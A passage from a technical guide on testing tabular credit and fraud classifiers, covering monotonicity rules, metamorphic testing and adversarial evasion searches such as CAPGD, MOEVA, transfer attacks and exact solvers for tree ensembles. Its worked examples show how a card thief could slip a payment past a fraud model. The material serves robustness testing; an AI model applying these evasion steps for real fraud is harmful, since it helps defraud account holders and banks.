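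Koklev measured how much the constraints reduce accuracy on five credit datasets. One measure was AUC, the probability that a model gives a random defaulter a higher risk than a random borrower who repaid. The constraints lowered AUC by at most 2.9%, and by 0.2% or less on the two largest datasets. But AUC depends only on how the model ranks borrowers. On data about Polish companies, where Koklev constrained 41 of the 64 features, the error in the predicted probabilities rose by about 13%. For a lender that sets interest rates from those probabilities, this increase would matter more than the small loss in AUC.

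The guarantee can also cover features computed from a customer's history. Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, notes that recent averages, maximums and counts never fall when one of the underlying values rises. If these features feed into a constrained tree ensemble, the whole system is monotone. A ratio can break the guarantee. If a fraud model uses the current payment divided by the customer's average payment, a larger payment last week raises the average, which lowers the ratio and can make today's payment look less suspicious.

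Some developers only penalize violations during training. Tan points out that this reduces violations but does not rule them out, and that the remaining ones are hard to audit. Even models with built-in constraints are worth testing. In Sharma and Wehrheim's experiment, two of the ten LightGBM models broke the rule despite their constraints, and only the solver method detected the violations.

#### When the rule is wrong

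Forcing a model to be monotone does harm if the real relationship isn't monotone. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (Wu, E and Chen, 2026) proposes rules for models that predict the risks of intensive-care patients. For sepsis, a temperature above 38.3 °C and one below 36 °C are both warning signs, so neither "higher is riskier" nor "lower is riskier" is right across the whole range. Payment amounts can have the same problem. Thieves sometimes test stolen card details with a tiny payment, so $1 may be more suspicious than $20. The tester could apply a "higher is riskier" rule only above $50, or drop it. Koklev leaves a feature unconstrained when the evidence about the direction of its effect is mixed.

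Wu and colleagues recommend checking a rule before using it by finding a medical guideline that supports it, asking clinicians, confirming the direction in real patient data and keeping the changed values within plausible limits. One rule in their pilot study on heart disease was that greater ST depression, a warning sign on a heart tracing, must not lower the predicted risk. Three models with AUCs of 0.849 to 0.900 broke this rule for 77% to 87% of the 61 test patients. The study's results are hard to interpret because it did not yet include the clinicians' review or the check against patient data.

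Wu and colleagues conclude that the models conflict with medical knowledge, but reversed labels could also explain the result. They report heart disease in 54.5% of the 303 patients, whereas the original dataset records it in 139, or 46%. A widely shared copy of the data uses 1 for patients without the disease, so reading 1 as disease would produce the higher figure. If the pilot used that copy, many of the violations come from the reversed labels and not from what the models learned. Checking the direction of each rule in the training data would probably have exposed the problem.

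### Which violations an applicant could use

Suppose that a lender's model predicts risk on a scale from 0 to 100, and the lender refuses applications that score 50 or more. The tester wants to check that larger arrears, meaning overdue payments on other debts, never lower the risk. The tester takes 500 applications, raises the arrears of each in five steps of $200 and compares every version with the one before it. This gives 500 × 5 = 2,500 pairs. If the risk falls in 40 pairs, which come from 12 applications, the violation rates are:

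40 / 2,500 = 1.6% of pairs

12 / 500 = 2.4% of records

The second figure gives a better idea of how many applicants the fault affects, because one faulty region of the model can produce several violations on the same record. Both figures depend on the step size, because the test misses any dip in risk that falls entirely between two steps. Tree models can have very narrow dips, known as glitches.

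*Talking Trees* (2025) instead uses a single index of monotonicity, which is 1 when there are no violations and 0 when violations and non-violations are equally common. The index would be close to 1 here. None of these figures shows whether an applicant could benefit from a violation.

To profit, the applicant must be able to produce the change, it must turn a refusal into an approval, and no other check may stop the loan. Raising one's arrears is easy, since it only takes a missed payment. Suppose that the lender also has a separate rule refusing anyone with more than $1,000 in arrears. The 12 records might then divide like this:

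| What the model does as arrears rise | Records | Violating pairs | Can the applicant use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk falls, but the model still refuses the loan | 5 | 17 | No |
| The risk falls, but the model already approved the loan | 4 | 13 | No |
| Refusal turns into approval, but only above $1,000 | 2 | 7 | No, because the separate rule refuses the loan |
| Refusal turns into approval below $1,000 | 1 | 3 | Yes |

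The model's predictions for the last record look like this:

| Arrears | Predicted risk | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|
| $200 (original) | 54 | Refuse |
| $400 | 52 | Refuse |
| $600 | 48 | Approve |
| $800 | 47 | Approve |
| $1,000 | 51 | Refuse |
| $1,200 | 55 | Refuse |

The applicant can get the loan by leaving another $400 of debt unpaid. Only 0.2% of records have a violation that an applicant could use, compared with 2.4% that have any violation.

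The lender should still fix the others if it can. Two of them depend on the separate rule staying in force, and a different approval threshold could make more of them usable. Violations can also hurt honest applicants. For example, if someone like the applicant above started with $600 in arrears and paid off $400, they would go from approval to refusal.

### Why a model can obey the rules and still fail

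The payment model satisfies a directional rule for each of its features. Larger values of `amount`, `sum24`, `n24` and `new_device` always raise the score, and a larger `account_age_days` always lowers it. The thief can still get the $900 payment through by switching to the victim's phone, which lowers the score from 77 to 52. The score should fall, because a known device makes a payment look safer, but it falls too far.

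Monotonicity limits only the direction of a change, so *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) adds two other properties. Stability limits how far the score may move when a particular feature changes. High confidence requires that if a case scores high enough, an attacker cannot get it past the classifier by changing only features that take little time, effort or money to change. In the payment model, suppose that a thief can easily switch to a known device, which lowers the score by 25 points. Payments that scored 85 or more stay flagged after the switch, and those that scored from 60 to just under 85 go through.

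Account age causes a different failure, which a must-change rule can detect. Suppose an account's only payment of the day is an ordinary $300 payment from a known device. If it were instead a thief's fifteenth $300 payment that day, `sum24` would rise from 300 to 4,500 and `n24` from 1 to 15. `new_device` would stay at 0, because the account would already have used the thief's device. Before the deduction for account age, the score would rise from 24 to 136.

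On a 100-day-old account, the deduction is 5 points and the bank flags the payment. On an account more than 1,520 days old, a little over four years, the deduction exceeds 76 points and the payment goes through. The decision stays the same even though the true label has changed from legitimate to fraudulent. Testing the rule that older accounts must not look riskier doesn't expose this error, because the model satisfies the rule.

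Adding more rules would catch more faults, but passing them all would not prove that the model is safe. Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets "only have negative predictive power", meaning they can show that a model is wrong near a particular case but cannot confirm that it is right. The same applies to any set of rules tested on selected records.

For the payment model, a first set of rules might look like this:

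| Rule | Reason | Exception | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the amounts of the day's two earlier payments must not change the score | Their order usually says little about who is paying now | A tiny payment came first, to test whether the stolen details worked | Passes |
| A theft must stay flagged if the thief switches to a known device | The thief still has no right to the money | The supposed theft was really a payment by the owner | Fails: the score falls from 77 to 52 |
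| Raising `amount` and recomputing `sum24` must not lower the score | A thief gains more from a larger payment | Tiny payments can be tests of stolen details | Passes: each extra $100 adds 3 points |
| Switching from a known device to a new one must not lower the score | A new device is more likely to belong to a stranger | The owner has reported the known device stolen | Passes: the switch adds 25 points |
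| Greater account age must not raise the score | An older account has a longer record of normal use | An old account suddenly becomes active after years without payments | Passes: each extra 100 days subtracts 5 points |
| An ordinary $300 payment must become flagged if it is instead a thief's fifteenth that day | The true label changes from legitimate to fraudulent | The owner confirms having made all 15 payments | Fails on accounts more than 1,520 days old |

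## Searching for changes that evade the model

Some programs that search for evasions use only the model's decisions, some use its scores, and some also need its gradients, which show how a small change in each feature affects the score. Computing gradients usually requires the model's weights, and it doesn't work for decision trees because their output changes in jumps.

Dyrmishi and colleagues counted 61 published attacks on tabular models. Of these, 32 are black-box, 23 are white-box and six fall in between. Only 21 have public code, which limits the choice for testers who don't want to program an attack from scratch.

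### Sweeps and random changes

The cheapest search is a sweep, which changes one thing about the record and tries its possible values in turn. It works on any model, even one that reveals only decisions. For the 77-point payment, with `sum24` and `n24` recomputed each time, a sweep gives:

| What the thief changes | Result |
|---|---|
| Device | Goes through from a known device, with 52 points |
| Amount | Goes through at $333 or less |
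| Time, up to 1 p.m. the next day | Never goes through; the lowest score is 62 |

A thief who can't get hold of a known device can still get an $830 payment through by waiting until 1 p.m. the next day. The sweep suggests a limit of only $333 because it never changes the time and the amount together.

Random search makes several changes at once. Suppose the program keeps the new device, draws an amount between $0 and $900 and picks one of three times: 3 p.m., 10 a.m. the next day or 1 p.m. the next day. About 65% of these payments go through, so the program finds an evasion almost immediately. Only about 1.2% both go through and exceed $800, so finding one takes about 80 tries on average.

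Random search gets much worse as the number of features grows. If an evasion needs ten features to land in the right half of their ranges, only one random record in 1,024 will work. Random search is still worth running as a baseline, because a more elaborate search is worth using only if it does better.

### Changes modelled on real records

Dyrmishi and colleagues describe an attack called A2PM that uses real records to decide which changes to try. It tracks the normal range of each numeric feature and stores the combinations of categories that occur together. It then raises or lowers a number within its range, or swaps in a stored combination. For a network connection, it can replace the protocol and connection state together, which avoids pairing a protocol with a state that never occurs with it.

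A2PM needs a sample of records and the model's outputs for its queries, but not the model's weights. Its intervals and stored combinations don't capture an equation such as the one for `sum24`, so a tester changing payment records would still have to recompute the totals after each change.

### Following the decision boundary

A search that sees only decisions can still home in on the point where the decision changes. Suppose the tester knows that a $100 payment from the new device goes through and the $900 payment does not. The program tries the amount halfway between them, keeps the half in which the decision changes, and repeats:

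| Amount tried | Points | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 65 | Flagged |
| $300 | 59 | Goes through |
| $400 | 62 | Flagged |
| $350 | 60.5 | Flagged |
| $325 | 59.75 | Goes through |

After five queries, the tester knows that the limit is between $325 and $350. The thief could not do this, because the bank freezes the account after the first flagged payment.

A record with many features can cross the boundary in many directions. Boundary Attack starts from a record that already gets the wanted decision and moves it towards the original in small random steps, keeping a step only if the decision stays the same. HopSkipJump makes many small random changes to a record on the boundary, uses the resulting decisions to estimate the best direction, moves the record that way, and then uses binary search to return to the boundary.

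Researchers developed both methods for images, where any value between two pixel values is possible. But a field that records whether a device is new or known can only be 0 or 1, so changing it to 0.5 makes the record invalid. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe a 2021 adaptation for fraud data that strictly checks feature types and counts a change as larger if a human inspector would be more likely to notice it.

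The 2025 attack by Kazoom and colleagues handles numbers and categories together. It works in three stages:

1. Change features at random, by larger and larger amounts, until the decision changes. Features with more influence on the prediction come up more often.
2. Halve the distance between the last record with the old decision and the first with the new one until the two are close together.
3. Move one feature at a time back towards its original value, and undo the move if the evasion stops working.

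The attack also has a high success rate against tree ensembles, but Kazoom and colleagues don't report the total number of queries it used. They allowed up to ten iterations per record, and one iteration can take several queries. They also rank the features with SHAP, a method for estimating how much each feature contributes to a prediction. SHAP normally requires running the model on many altered records and usually uses the model's scores, so an attacker who sees only decisions would need another way to get the ranking.

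Some of the successes may be cases where the model is right. On one dataset, the model uses the weights on a balance's two arms and their distances from the centre to predict which way the balance tips. Changing these values can change the right answer, so a 100% success rate there probably includes some correct predictions.

#### A comparison on network traffic

In November 2026, Silva and colleagues compared A2PM with three attacks from image research. The target was a tree ensemble that sorted network connections into benign traffic and several kinds of attack. It used four features and was 99.74% accurate. Besides Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, they ran ZOO, which estimates gradients by making small changes to a record and comparing the scores. The aim was to get 737 connections that the model had classed as attacks accepted as benign:

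| Search | Success with type rules enforced | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A2PM | 84.5% | 0.16 seconds |
| HopSkipJump | 48.3% | 163 seconds |
| Boundary Attack | 12.2% | 385 seconds |
| ZOO | None | 4.5 seconds |

ZOO probably failed because a tree ensemble's score usually stays exactly the same after a tiny change, which leaves nothing to compare.

Without the type rules, HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack both succeeded every time, but with impossible records. One HopSkipJump run produced values as high as 247,739 in columns that should contain only 0 or 1. In the versions with rules, Silva and colleagues corrected the records only after the search, which undid many of the evasions. The comparison therefore shows the drawback of applying the rules at the end more than any weakness in boundary search. It also covers only feature types, so it doesn't show whether an attack on a network would still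 work after a change of protocol.

### Finding the cheapest way through

If the tester has assigned a cost to each change, a program can search for the cheapest set of changes that evades the classifier. Kireev and colleagues treat the possible records as points in a network, where each link is one allowed change and its cost. The program repeatedly examines the unexamined record that costs least to reach, and stops at the first one that receives the desired decision.

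Suppose that a known device costs the thief $40, waiting until 1 p.m. the next day costs $10, and each $100 cut from the payment costs $100 in money forgone. The search takes two steps:

| Record examined | Cost | Points | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same payment, 1 p.m. the next day | $10 | 62 | Flagged |
| Same payment, known device | $40 | 52 | Goes through |

Every untested record costs more than $40, so the tester knows that no combination of these changes evades the model for less. The search needs only the model's decisions to guarantee this, but the number of records to test quickly becomes too large. Thirty features with ten possible values each give 10³⁰ records. Practical versions use the model's scores to try the most promising changes first, and may stop before finding the cheapest evasion.

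Graph searches can be slow. In a 2024 comparison by Simonetto and colleagues, a graph search against a model for intensive-care patients ran for almost three hours and lowered the share of records the model classified correctly from 79.7% to 73.1%. Their own attack, which combines the two methods described next, lowered it to 5.3% in 25 seconds.

### CAPGD: following the gradient

With the model's weights, a program can calculate which small change would help most instead of guessing. CAPGD, short for Constrained Adaptive Projected Gradient Descent, does this while also trying to keep the record valid. It raises the quantity

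L′(x) = ℓ(h(x), y) − Σ penalty(x, ωᵢ)

Here h(x) is the model's output for the record x, and y is the correct class. The loss ℓ grows as the output moves away from the correct class. The penalties are for breaking the validity rules ωᵢ, so raising L′ means getting closer to a wrong decision without breaking the rules.

Simonetto and colleagues set a limit ε on the distance from the original record and proceed as follows:

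1. Start from the original record, with a step size η of 2ε.
2. Take a trial step in the direction that raises L′ fastest. If the result is too far from the original, move it back to the nearest point within the limit. With P for this moving back, or projection, the trial record is z = P(xₖ + η∇L′(xₖ)).
3. Combine three quarters of the trial step with one quarter of the previous move, and project again: xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)). The first step has no previous move, so it uses the trial record alone.
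4. Repair the record by recomputing every feature that has a formula.
5. Remember the record with the highest L′ so far.
6. At set checkpoints, halve η if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised L′. Also halve it if the best L′ has not improved since then and the last checkpoint left η unchanged.
7. After ten steps, run the whole procedure again from a random point within the limit.

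For example, suppose the previous move cut the payment by $100 and the trial step would cut it by another $200. The combined move is a cut of 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 100 = $175, so the repair subtracts $175 from `sum24`. Carrying over part of the previous move, known as momentum, helps the search continue in a direction that has been working. The random start helps when searching near the original record leads only to invalid records.

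Simonetto and colleagues removed these parts one at a time to see which mattered. On the Lending Club loans, one network, TabNet, classified 30.4% of records correctly when the attack repaired the record only at the end, compared with 6.3% under the full attack. On the intensive-care data, that change made no difference to TabNet, but using a fixed schedule for the step size raised the share it classified correctly from 10.2% to 42.3%. Both starting points also helped the attack. If a tester finds few evasions with a simplified version, the missing part may therefore be the reason.

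Other attacks treat the rules differently. CaFA, by Ben-Tov and colleagues, first changes the record by following gradients, then uses a solver to make the result satisfy the mined rules (*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, 2026). *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* left CaFA out of its tests because the rule miner could not handle the number of constraints in the data. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) describes a method that fools a loan model about as well as CAPGD and breaks the rules by much smaller amounts, but the tester would still have to repair or discard any record that breaks a rule.

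#### Where gradients mislead

Gradient search handles categorical features badly. In the payment model, with `amount` scaled from 0 to 1 over a range of $5,000, a step that cuts the payment by $500 moves `new_device` from 1 to only about 0.98, which rounds back to 1. The search can keep cutting the amount without ever trying a known device, even though that switch alone is enough to evade the model.

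Large sets of rules can also make the search fail. Each of the 360 relations in the botnet data adds a term to the gradient. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues found that an earlier version of CAPGD produced no valid evasions on this data, even with 2,000 steps. They suggest that the many terms pull the search in conflicting directions.

### MOEVA: evolving a population

MOEVA, short for Multi-Objective Evolutionary Adversarial Attack, needs the model's scores but no gradients, so it also works on tree ensembles. It keeps a population of changed records and improves it over many generations. Simonetto and colleagues judge each record by three numbers, all of which should be low:

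- the model's score for the class the attacker wants to avoid
- the distance from the original record
- the sum of the penalties for broken rules

The procedure is:

1. Fill the population with copies of the original record. These are valid, which makes valid descendants easier to produce.
2. Pick pairs of parents at random. Each child takes a run of neighbouring columns from one parent and the remaining columns from the other.
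3. Change some of the child's mutable features at random, keeping each within its own bounds.
4. Calculate the three numbers for every parent and child.
5. Keep the records that no other record beats, then the next best group, until the population is full again. One record beats another if it is at least as good on all three numbers and better on at least one. If a group is too large to fit, choose records from it that differ from one another.
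6. Repeat for a set number of generations. A record in the final population is a successful evasion if it gets the wrong decision, lies within the distance limit and has a penalty of zero.

The payment model shows how the comparison works. Here the distance is the straight-line distance after scaling, and lower points are better for the thief:

| Record | Points | Distance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
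| Original payment | 77 | 0 | 0 |
| Known device | 52 | 1 | 0 |
| Amount cut to $300, `sum24` recomputed | 59 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Amount cut to $300, `sum24` left alone | 65 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Amount raised to $1,000, `sum24` recomputed | 80 | 0.02 | 0 |

The original beats the $1,000 payment, which scores higher and is further away. None of the remaining four beats another. The faulty $300 payment survives because it is slightly closer to the original than the correct one. Keeping an invalid record can be useful, since a later change to `sum24` may turn it into a valid evasion. Mixing parents also helps to find combinations of changes. If one parent has a smaller amount and another has a later payment time, their child can have both.

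With the usual settings of 100 generations of 100 children each, MOEVA needs about 10,000 queries to the model for every starting record.

In the 2021 experiments, MOEVA found valid evasions for 97.5% of the loans it tried against a neural network. It succeeded on 5.4% to 41.5% of records against random forests on four datasets.

### CAA: sending only the failures to the slower search

CAA, the Constrained Adaptive Attack, first runs CAPGD on every record and checks whether each result is valid, within the distance limit and wrongly classified. It then runs MOEVA only on the records whose results fail this check.

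Running CAPGD first saves time because it is much faster than MOEVA. For one network trained on the Lending Club loans, CAPGD took about a second, CAA took ten seconds and MOEVA took 50. Running both also finds more evasions than running either alone. In a comparison that also included a graph search, Simonetto and colleagues found 477 starting records that only CAPGD could turn into evasions and 953 that only MOEVA could.

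They tested CAA in 2024 on four datasets with five kinds of neural network. The attacks started from bad loans, phishing addresses, botnet traffic and intensive-care patients who died, and had to stay within an L2 distance of 0.5. These results show the share of records still classified correctly, so lower figures mean a more successful attack:

| Data and network | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
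|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans (LCLD), RLN | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Loans (LCLD), TabTransformer | 69.5% | 27.1% | 10.7% | 7.9% |
| Loans (LCLD), STG | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Phishing (URL), TabNet | 93.4% | 19.3% | 17.5% | 11.0% |
| Intensive care (WiDS), TabNet | 79.7% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% |
| Botnets (CTU), TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Botnets (CTU), VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 40.8% |
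| Botnets (CTU), STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

On the botnet data, CAPGD found no changes that evaded any of the five networks. A tester who had run only CAPGD would have concluded that TabNet was extremely robust on this data, although MOEVA evaded it with every record. CAA takes slightly longer than MOEVA in such cases, because the time spent on CAPGD is wasted.

Only the graph search did better than CAA in the comparison, and only against STG on the loan data. It left STG with 53.0% accuracy, compared with 53.6% under CAA, but took more than three times as long. A distance limit of 0.5 would exclude changes such as the thief's switch to a known device.

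In 2025, *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* extended the test to tree ensembles and to TabPFNv2 and TabICL, two foundation models for tabular data. CAPGD can't attack the tree ensembles, so for them CAA amounts to MOEVA alone:

| Model | Loans, before and after CAA | Phishing, before and after | Intensive care, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
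| Random forest | 64.6% → 27.5% | 95.9% → 48.3% | 49.3% → 11.0% |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |

The newer models are about as easy to evade as the older ones. Testing with CAPGD alone again made one model look harder to evade than it is, since TabICL still classified 82.9% of the phishing addresses correctly.

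Many researchers have since trained generative models to produce evasions directly, which is fast once training is done. But Dyrmishi and colleagues report that most of these models performed worse than the best gradient and search attacks in the only direct comparison they found.

### Attacking a copy

In a transfer attack, an attacker without the weights trains a substitute model, known as a surrogate, on similar data. The attacker runs a white-box search on the surrogate and then tries the results on the target. This works when both models make the same mistakes, and it needs no queries to the target until the final attempt. That suits the thief in the running example, who can't risk a flagged payment.

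The 2025 study tried this with every pair of its nine models. On the loan data, the choice of surrogate made an enormous difference:

| Target | No attack | CAA on the target itself | Transfer from VIME | Transfer from STG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 64.6% | 27.5% | 6.5% | 55.4% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% | 10.3% | 10.2% | 58.5% |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.6% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 52.1% |
| TabICL | 59.6% | 10.1% | 8.8% | 52.2% |

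STG is a poor surrogate partly because it is hard to evade, which leaves the attacker few successful records to transfer. VIME worked very well here but much less well on the phishing data, where TabPFNv2 still classified 90.0% of VIME's records correctly. An attacker can't know in advance which surrogate will work, but a tester can try several and report the results for each.

Foundation models need no separate training, which makes surrogates easier to build. On the intensive-care data, a surrogate with a tenth of the target's example rows did almost as well as one with all of them. On the phishing data, having the exact rows helped more.

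Researchers don't test transfer very often. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that only 15 of the 53 studies they reviewed had done so.

### When a search finds nothing

A failed attack shows only that this method, with these settings, did not find an evasion. In the table above, the random forest still classified 27.5% of the loans correctly under direct attack, but transferred records reduced this to 6.5%. Valid evasions therefore existed for many of the loans where the direct search had found none.

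Some attacks succeed only when the search runs longer. After 100 generations of CAA, one network, RLN, still classified 94.0% of the botnet records correctly. This fell to 24.1% after 200 generations and to zero after 1,000. VIME's accuracy fell from 40.8% to 0.2%. TabTransformer and STG stayed above 95%, so either they are more robust on this data or evading them requires a different kind of search. Giving CAPGD more steps made little difference on any of the datasets.

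Results that can't be right are another sign of a weak search. Raising the distance limit keeps all the earlier options available, so it can't make a model harder to evade. But when Simonetto and colleagues raised the limit from 1 to 5 on the loan data, the share that STG classified correctly rose from 38.5% to 48.9%. The search had missed evasions that it could find under the stricter limit. In the test by Silva and colleagues, Boundary Attack changed more predictions when it aimed at one particular class than when any wrong class would do. Reaching any wrong class should be at least as easy as reaching a particular one.

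To find out what went wrong, the tester can count valid records and wrong decisions separately. The 2021 version of CAPGD gave these results on the loan data:

| Result | Share of starting records |
|---|---|
| Found a valid record within the distance limit | 61.7% |
| Found a record with the wrong decision | 22.0% |
| Found one record that was both | 9.9% |

Here the search had trouble finding valid records and causing wrong decisions, and even more trouble doing both at once. MOEVA had a different problem with a random forest on the botnet data. It found valid records every time, but the forest misclassified changed versions of only 7.6% of the starting records, even when invalid versions were counted. Better handling of the validity rules would not have helped much, so the next step would be a longer search or a surrogate model.

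The choice of attacks can determine whether a model is rated robust. Silva and colleagues combine their results into a robustness score from 0 to 100. The network traffic model scored 83, or "very robust", when they averaged the results of attacks that ignored the type rules, discounting the impossible records. It scored 13, or "not robust", when they used the most effective attack that followed the rules.

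A tester should write something like "CAPGD with ten steps and MOEVA with 100 generations found no evasion within a distance of 0.5", not "the model is robust". For tree ensembles, a solver can sometimes prove that no evasion exists within that distance.

### Choosing a search

The choice depends mainly on access and on how many queries the tester can make for each record:

| Access | Queries per record | Where to start | What to try next |
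|---|---|---|---|
| Similar data only | One final attempt | Transfer from one surrogate | Other kinds of surrogate |
| Decisions | Up to a few hundred | Sweeps and random valid changes | A2PM, if sample records are available |
| Decisions | Thousands | Boundary search that enforces the rules at every step | Transfer, with boundary search starting from the results |
| Scores | Up to a few hundred | Sweeps, then a graph search guided by the scores | Transfer |
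| Scores | 10,000 or more | MOEVA | More generations, then transfer |
| Weights of a neural network | 10,000 or more | CAA | More generations for MOEVA, then transfer |
| Full access to a tree ensemble | 10,000 or more | MOEVA | Transfer from a neural network, then a solver |

The query counts are rough guides. Simple methods are worth running even with full access, because they take little compute and their results are easy to check by hand. For the payment model, a sweep finds the known device immediately, while a gradient search may miss it.

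The attacker's knowledge of the data and its rules also matters. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) defines five levels of access, from the full model and training data down to separate data from the same source. It combines each level with an attacker who knows the validity rules and one who doesn't, which gives ten scenarios. An attacker who doesn't know the rules may send an impossible record, which a system that checks for such records can reject however the model classifies it.

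The tester can estimate how often the payment thief's first attempt could succeed by building surrogate models, choosing one changed payment from each, and counting how many of these payments the classifier fails to catch.

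## Testing tree ensembles and proving that no evasion exists

Many fraud and credit models are tree ensembles, which need separate treatment. Gradient-based attacks fail on them, which can make a vulnerable model look robust. A tree ensemble also divides all possible records into a finite number of groups, so a program can sometimes check every group and prove that no evasion exists.

### A model made of boxes

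A decision tree asks a series of questions, such as whether the amount is below $250, and ends at a leaf that holds a number of points. The ensemble adds up the points from all its trees. Suppose the bank replaces its linear payment model with three small trees and still flags payments at 60 points or more:

| Tree | Points |
|---|---|
| `amount` | 10 below $250, 30 from $250, 20 from $510, 35 from $1,000 |
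| `sum24` | 10 below $600, 15 from $600, 25 from $1,030, 30 from $1,600, 35 from $2,000 |
| `new_device` | 20 for a new device, 0 for a known one |

The thief's $900 payment, with `sum24` at 1,400, scores 20 + 25 + 20 = 65. If the thief cuts the payment by $1, it reaches the same leaf in every tree and the score stays at 65. The score changes only when a value crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

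The three thresholds on `amount` and the four on `sum24` cut the possible pairs of values into 4 × 5 = 20 boxes. All payments in a box get the same score. For a new device, the scores are:

| `amount` | `sum24` below 600 | 600 to 1,030 | 1,030 to 1,600 | 1,600 to 2,000 | 2,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 250 | 40 | 45 | 55 | 60 | 65 |
| 250 to 510 | 60 | 65 | 75 | 80 | 85 |
| 510 to 1,000 | 50 | 55 | 65 | 70 | 75 |
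| 1,000 or more | 65 | 70 | 80 | 85 | 90 |

Five boxes score below 60. The account's earlier payments totaled $500, so the thief can reach only pairs where `sum24` is the amount plus 500. Those pairs fall in eight boxes, three of which score below 60. These three contain payments below $100, from $100 to just under $250, and from $510 to just under $530.

The largest payment the thief can get through from the new device that day is therefore $529.99. A sweep down from $900 in steps of $100 would have missed it, because the bank flags every amount tested until $200.

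### Attacks that mistake flatness for robustness

ZOO estimates gradients by nudging features slightly, so on a tree ensemble it has no direction to follow unless a nudge crosses a split threshold. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) measured how misleading this can be by using ZOO, HopSkipJump and Square Attack against random forests and XGBoost models trained on phishing and network-traffic data. Square Attack makes random changes to blocks of features and keeps those that increase the model's error, so it needs scores but no gradients.

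Each feature could change by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The table gives accuracy averaged over a range of limits from 0 to 0.3, so a lower figure means a stronger attack:

| Data and model | No attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, random forest | 97.7% | 91.5% | 80.5% | 79.3% |
| Phishing, XGBoost | 98.1% | 98.0% | 65.3% | 36.2% |
| UNSW-NB15 traffic, random forest | 96.4% | 80.6% | 84.4% | 18.4% |
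| UNSW-NB15 traffic, XGBoost | 97.4% | 88.6% | 80.6% | 29.9% |
| NF-ToN-IoT traffic, random forest | 99.8% | 67.9% | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| NF-ToN-IoT traffic, XGBoost | 99.8% | 97.3% | 51.6% | 46.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 traffic, random forest | 99.8% | 65.4% | 61.9% | 49.2% |
| HIKARI-2021 traffic, XGBoost | 99.9% | 99.7% | 89.4% | 43.8% |

A tester who ran only ZOO would conclude that XGBoost was almost impossible to evade on three of the four datasets. On the phishing data, ZOO made 980 queries per record at each limit, compared with 150 for Square Attack, so it did not lack queries. Raising ZOO's steps from 20 to 200 did not change its results against XGBoost on that data. Over five repetitions with different random seeds, the average gap between the two attacks on XGBoost was 53 to 58 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

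Random forests also divide the input space into boxes, but ZOO did better against them. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute this to averaging many trees, which they say makes the surface smoother. Their forests also had deeper trees than their XGBoost models, so each nudge could probably cross more thresholds.

The Square Attack figures may count impossible records as evasions, because none of the attacks enforced validity rules. Rajhans and Khawarev describe the phishing features as having two or three possible values. For a yes-or-no feature, 0.3 standard deviations is at most 0.15, which is too small to turn a 0 into a 1. If their description is right, the phishing evasions are records that could not exist. The comparison still shows that ZOO missed nearby changes in the prediction, but it doesn't show that a phisher could exploit them.

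Rajhans and Khawarev then retrained the models with extra records produced by Square Attack, equal in number to a quarter of the training set. Average accuracy under Square Attack changed as follows:

| Data and model | Change after retraining |
|---|---|
| Phishing, XGBoost | Up 38.3 points, from 37.2% to 75.5% |
| UNSW-NB15, random forest | Up 15.6 points, from 18.4% to 34.0% |
| UNSW-NB15, XGBoost | Up 7.5 points |
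| Phishing, random forest | Down 4.9 points, from 76.9% to 72.0% |

They suspect that the added changes were too large for the phishing forest, which was already fairly robust. For XGBoost on the same data, retraining lowered accuracy under ZOO from 97.7% to 92.8% but doubled accuracy under the stronger attack. A tester relying on ZOO alone would have thought that the retraining had done harm.

Some researchers still treat flat scores as a defence. In *SHIELD-IDS*, Zaman and Shahzad (2026) added XGBoost and LightGBM to a network intrusion detector partly because their gradients are zero almost everywhere. They ran a gradient attack on a neural network and the ZOO attack on a random forest, but never attacked XGBoost or LightGBM directly. Their full defence reached 84.5% accuracy on the altered traffic, while an undefended support vector machine, a simpler classifier, reached 86.5%. The support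 vector machine's precision and F1 score were exactly those of a model that gives every connection the same label.

For tree ensembles, a tester should therefore use MOEVA, or Square Attack with validity rules added.

### Finding the smallest change exactly

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) showed how to find the smallest change that evades a tree ensemble. It writes the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, which minimises a quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. A general-purpose solver then solves it. The program for the payment has four parts.

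**Thresholds.** The variable p₂₅₀ is 1 if the amount is below $250 and 0 otherwise, and p₅₁₀ and p₁₀₀₀ work the same way. An amount below $250 is also below $510, so the program requires

p₂₅₀ ≤ p₅₁₀ ≤ p₁₀₀₀

**Leaves.** Suppose that the `amount` tree first asks whether the payment is below $510, then whether it is below $250 or below $1,000. Its four leaves get variables l₁ to l₄, in order of amount, and the one the payment reaches is 1. These constraints make the leaves agree with the thresholds:

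l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1

l₁ + l₂ = p₅₁₀

l₁ ≤ p₂₅₀ ≤ 1 − l₂

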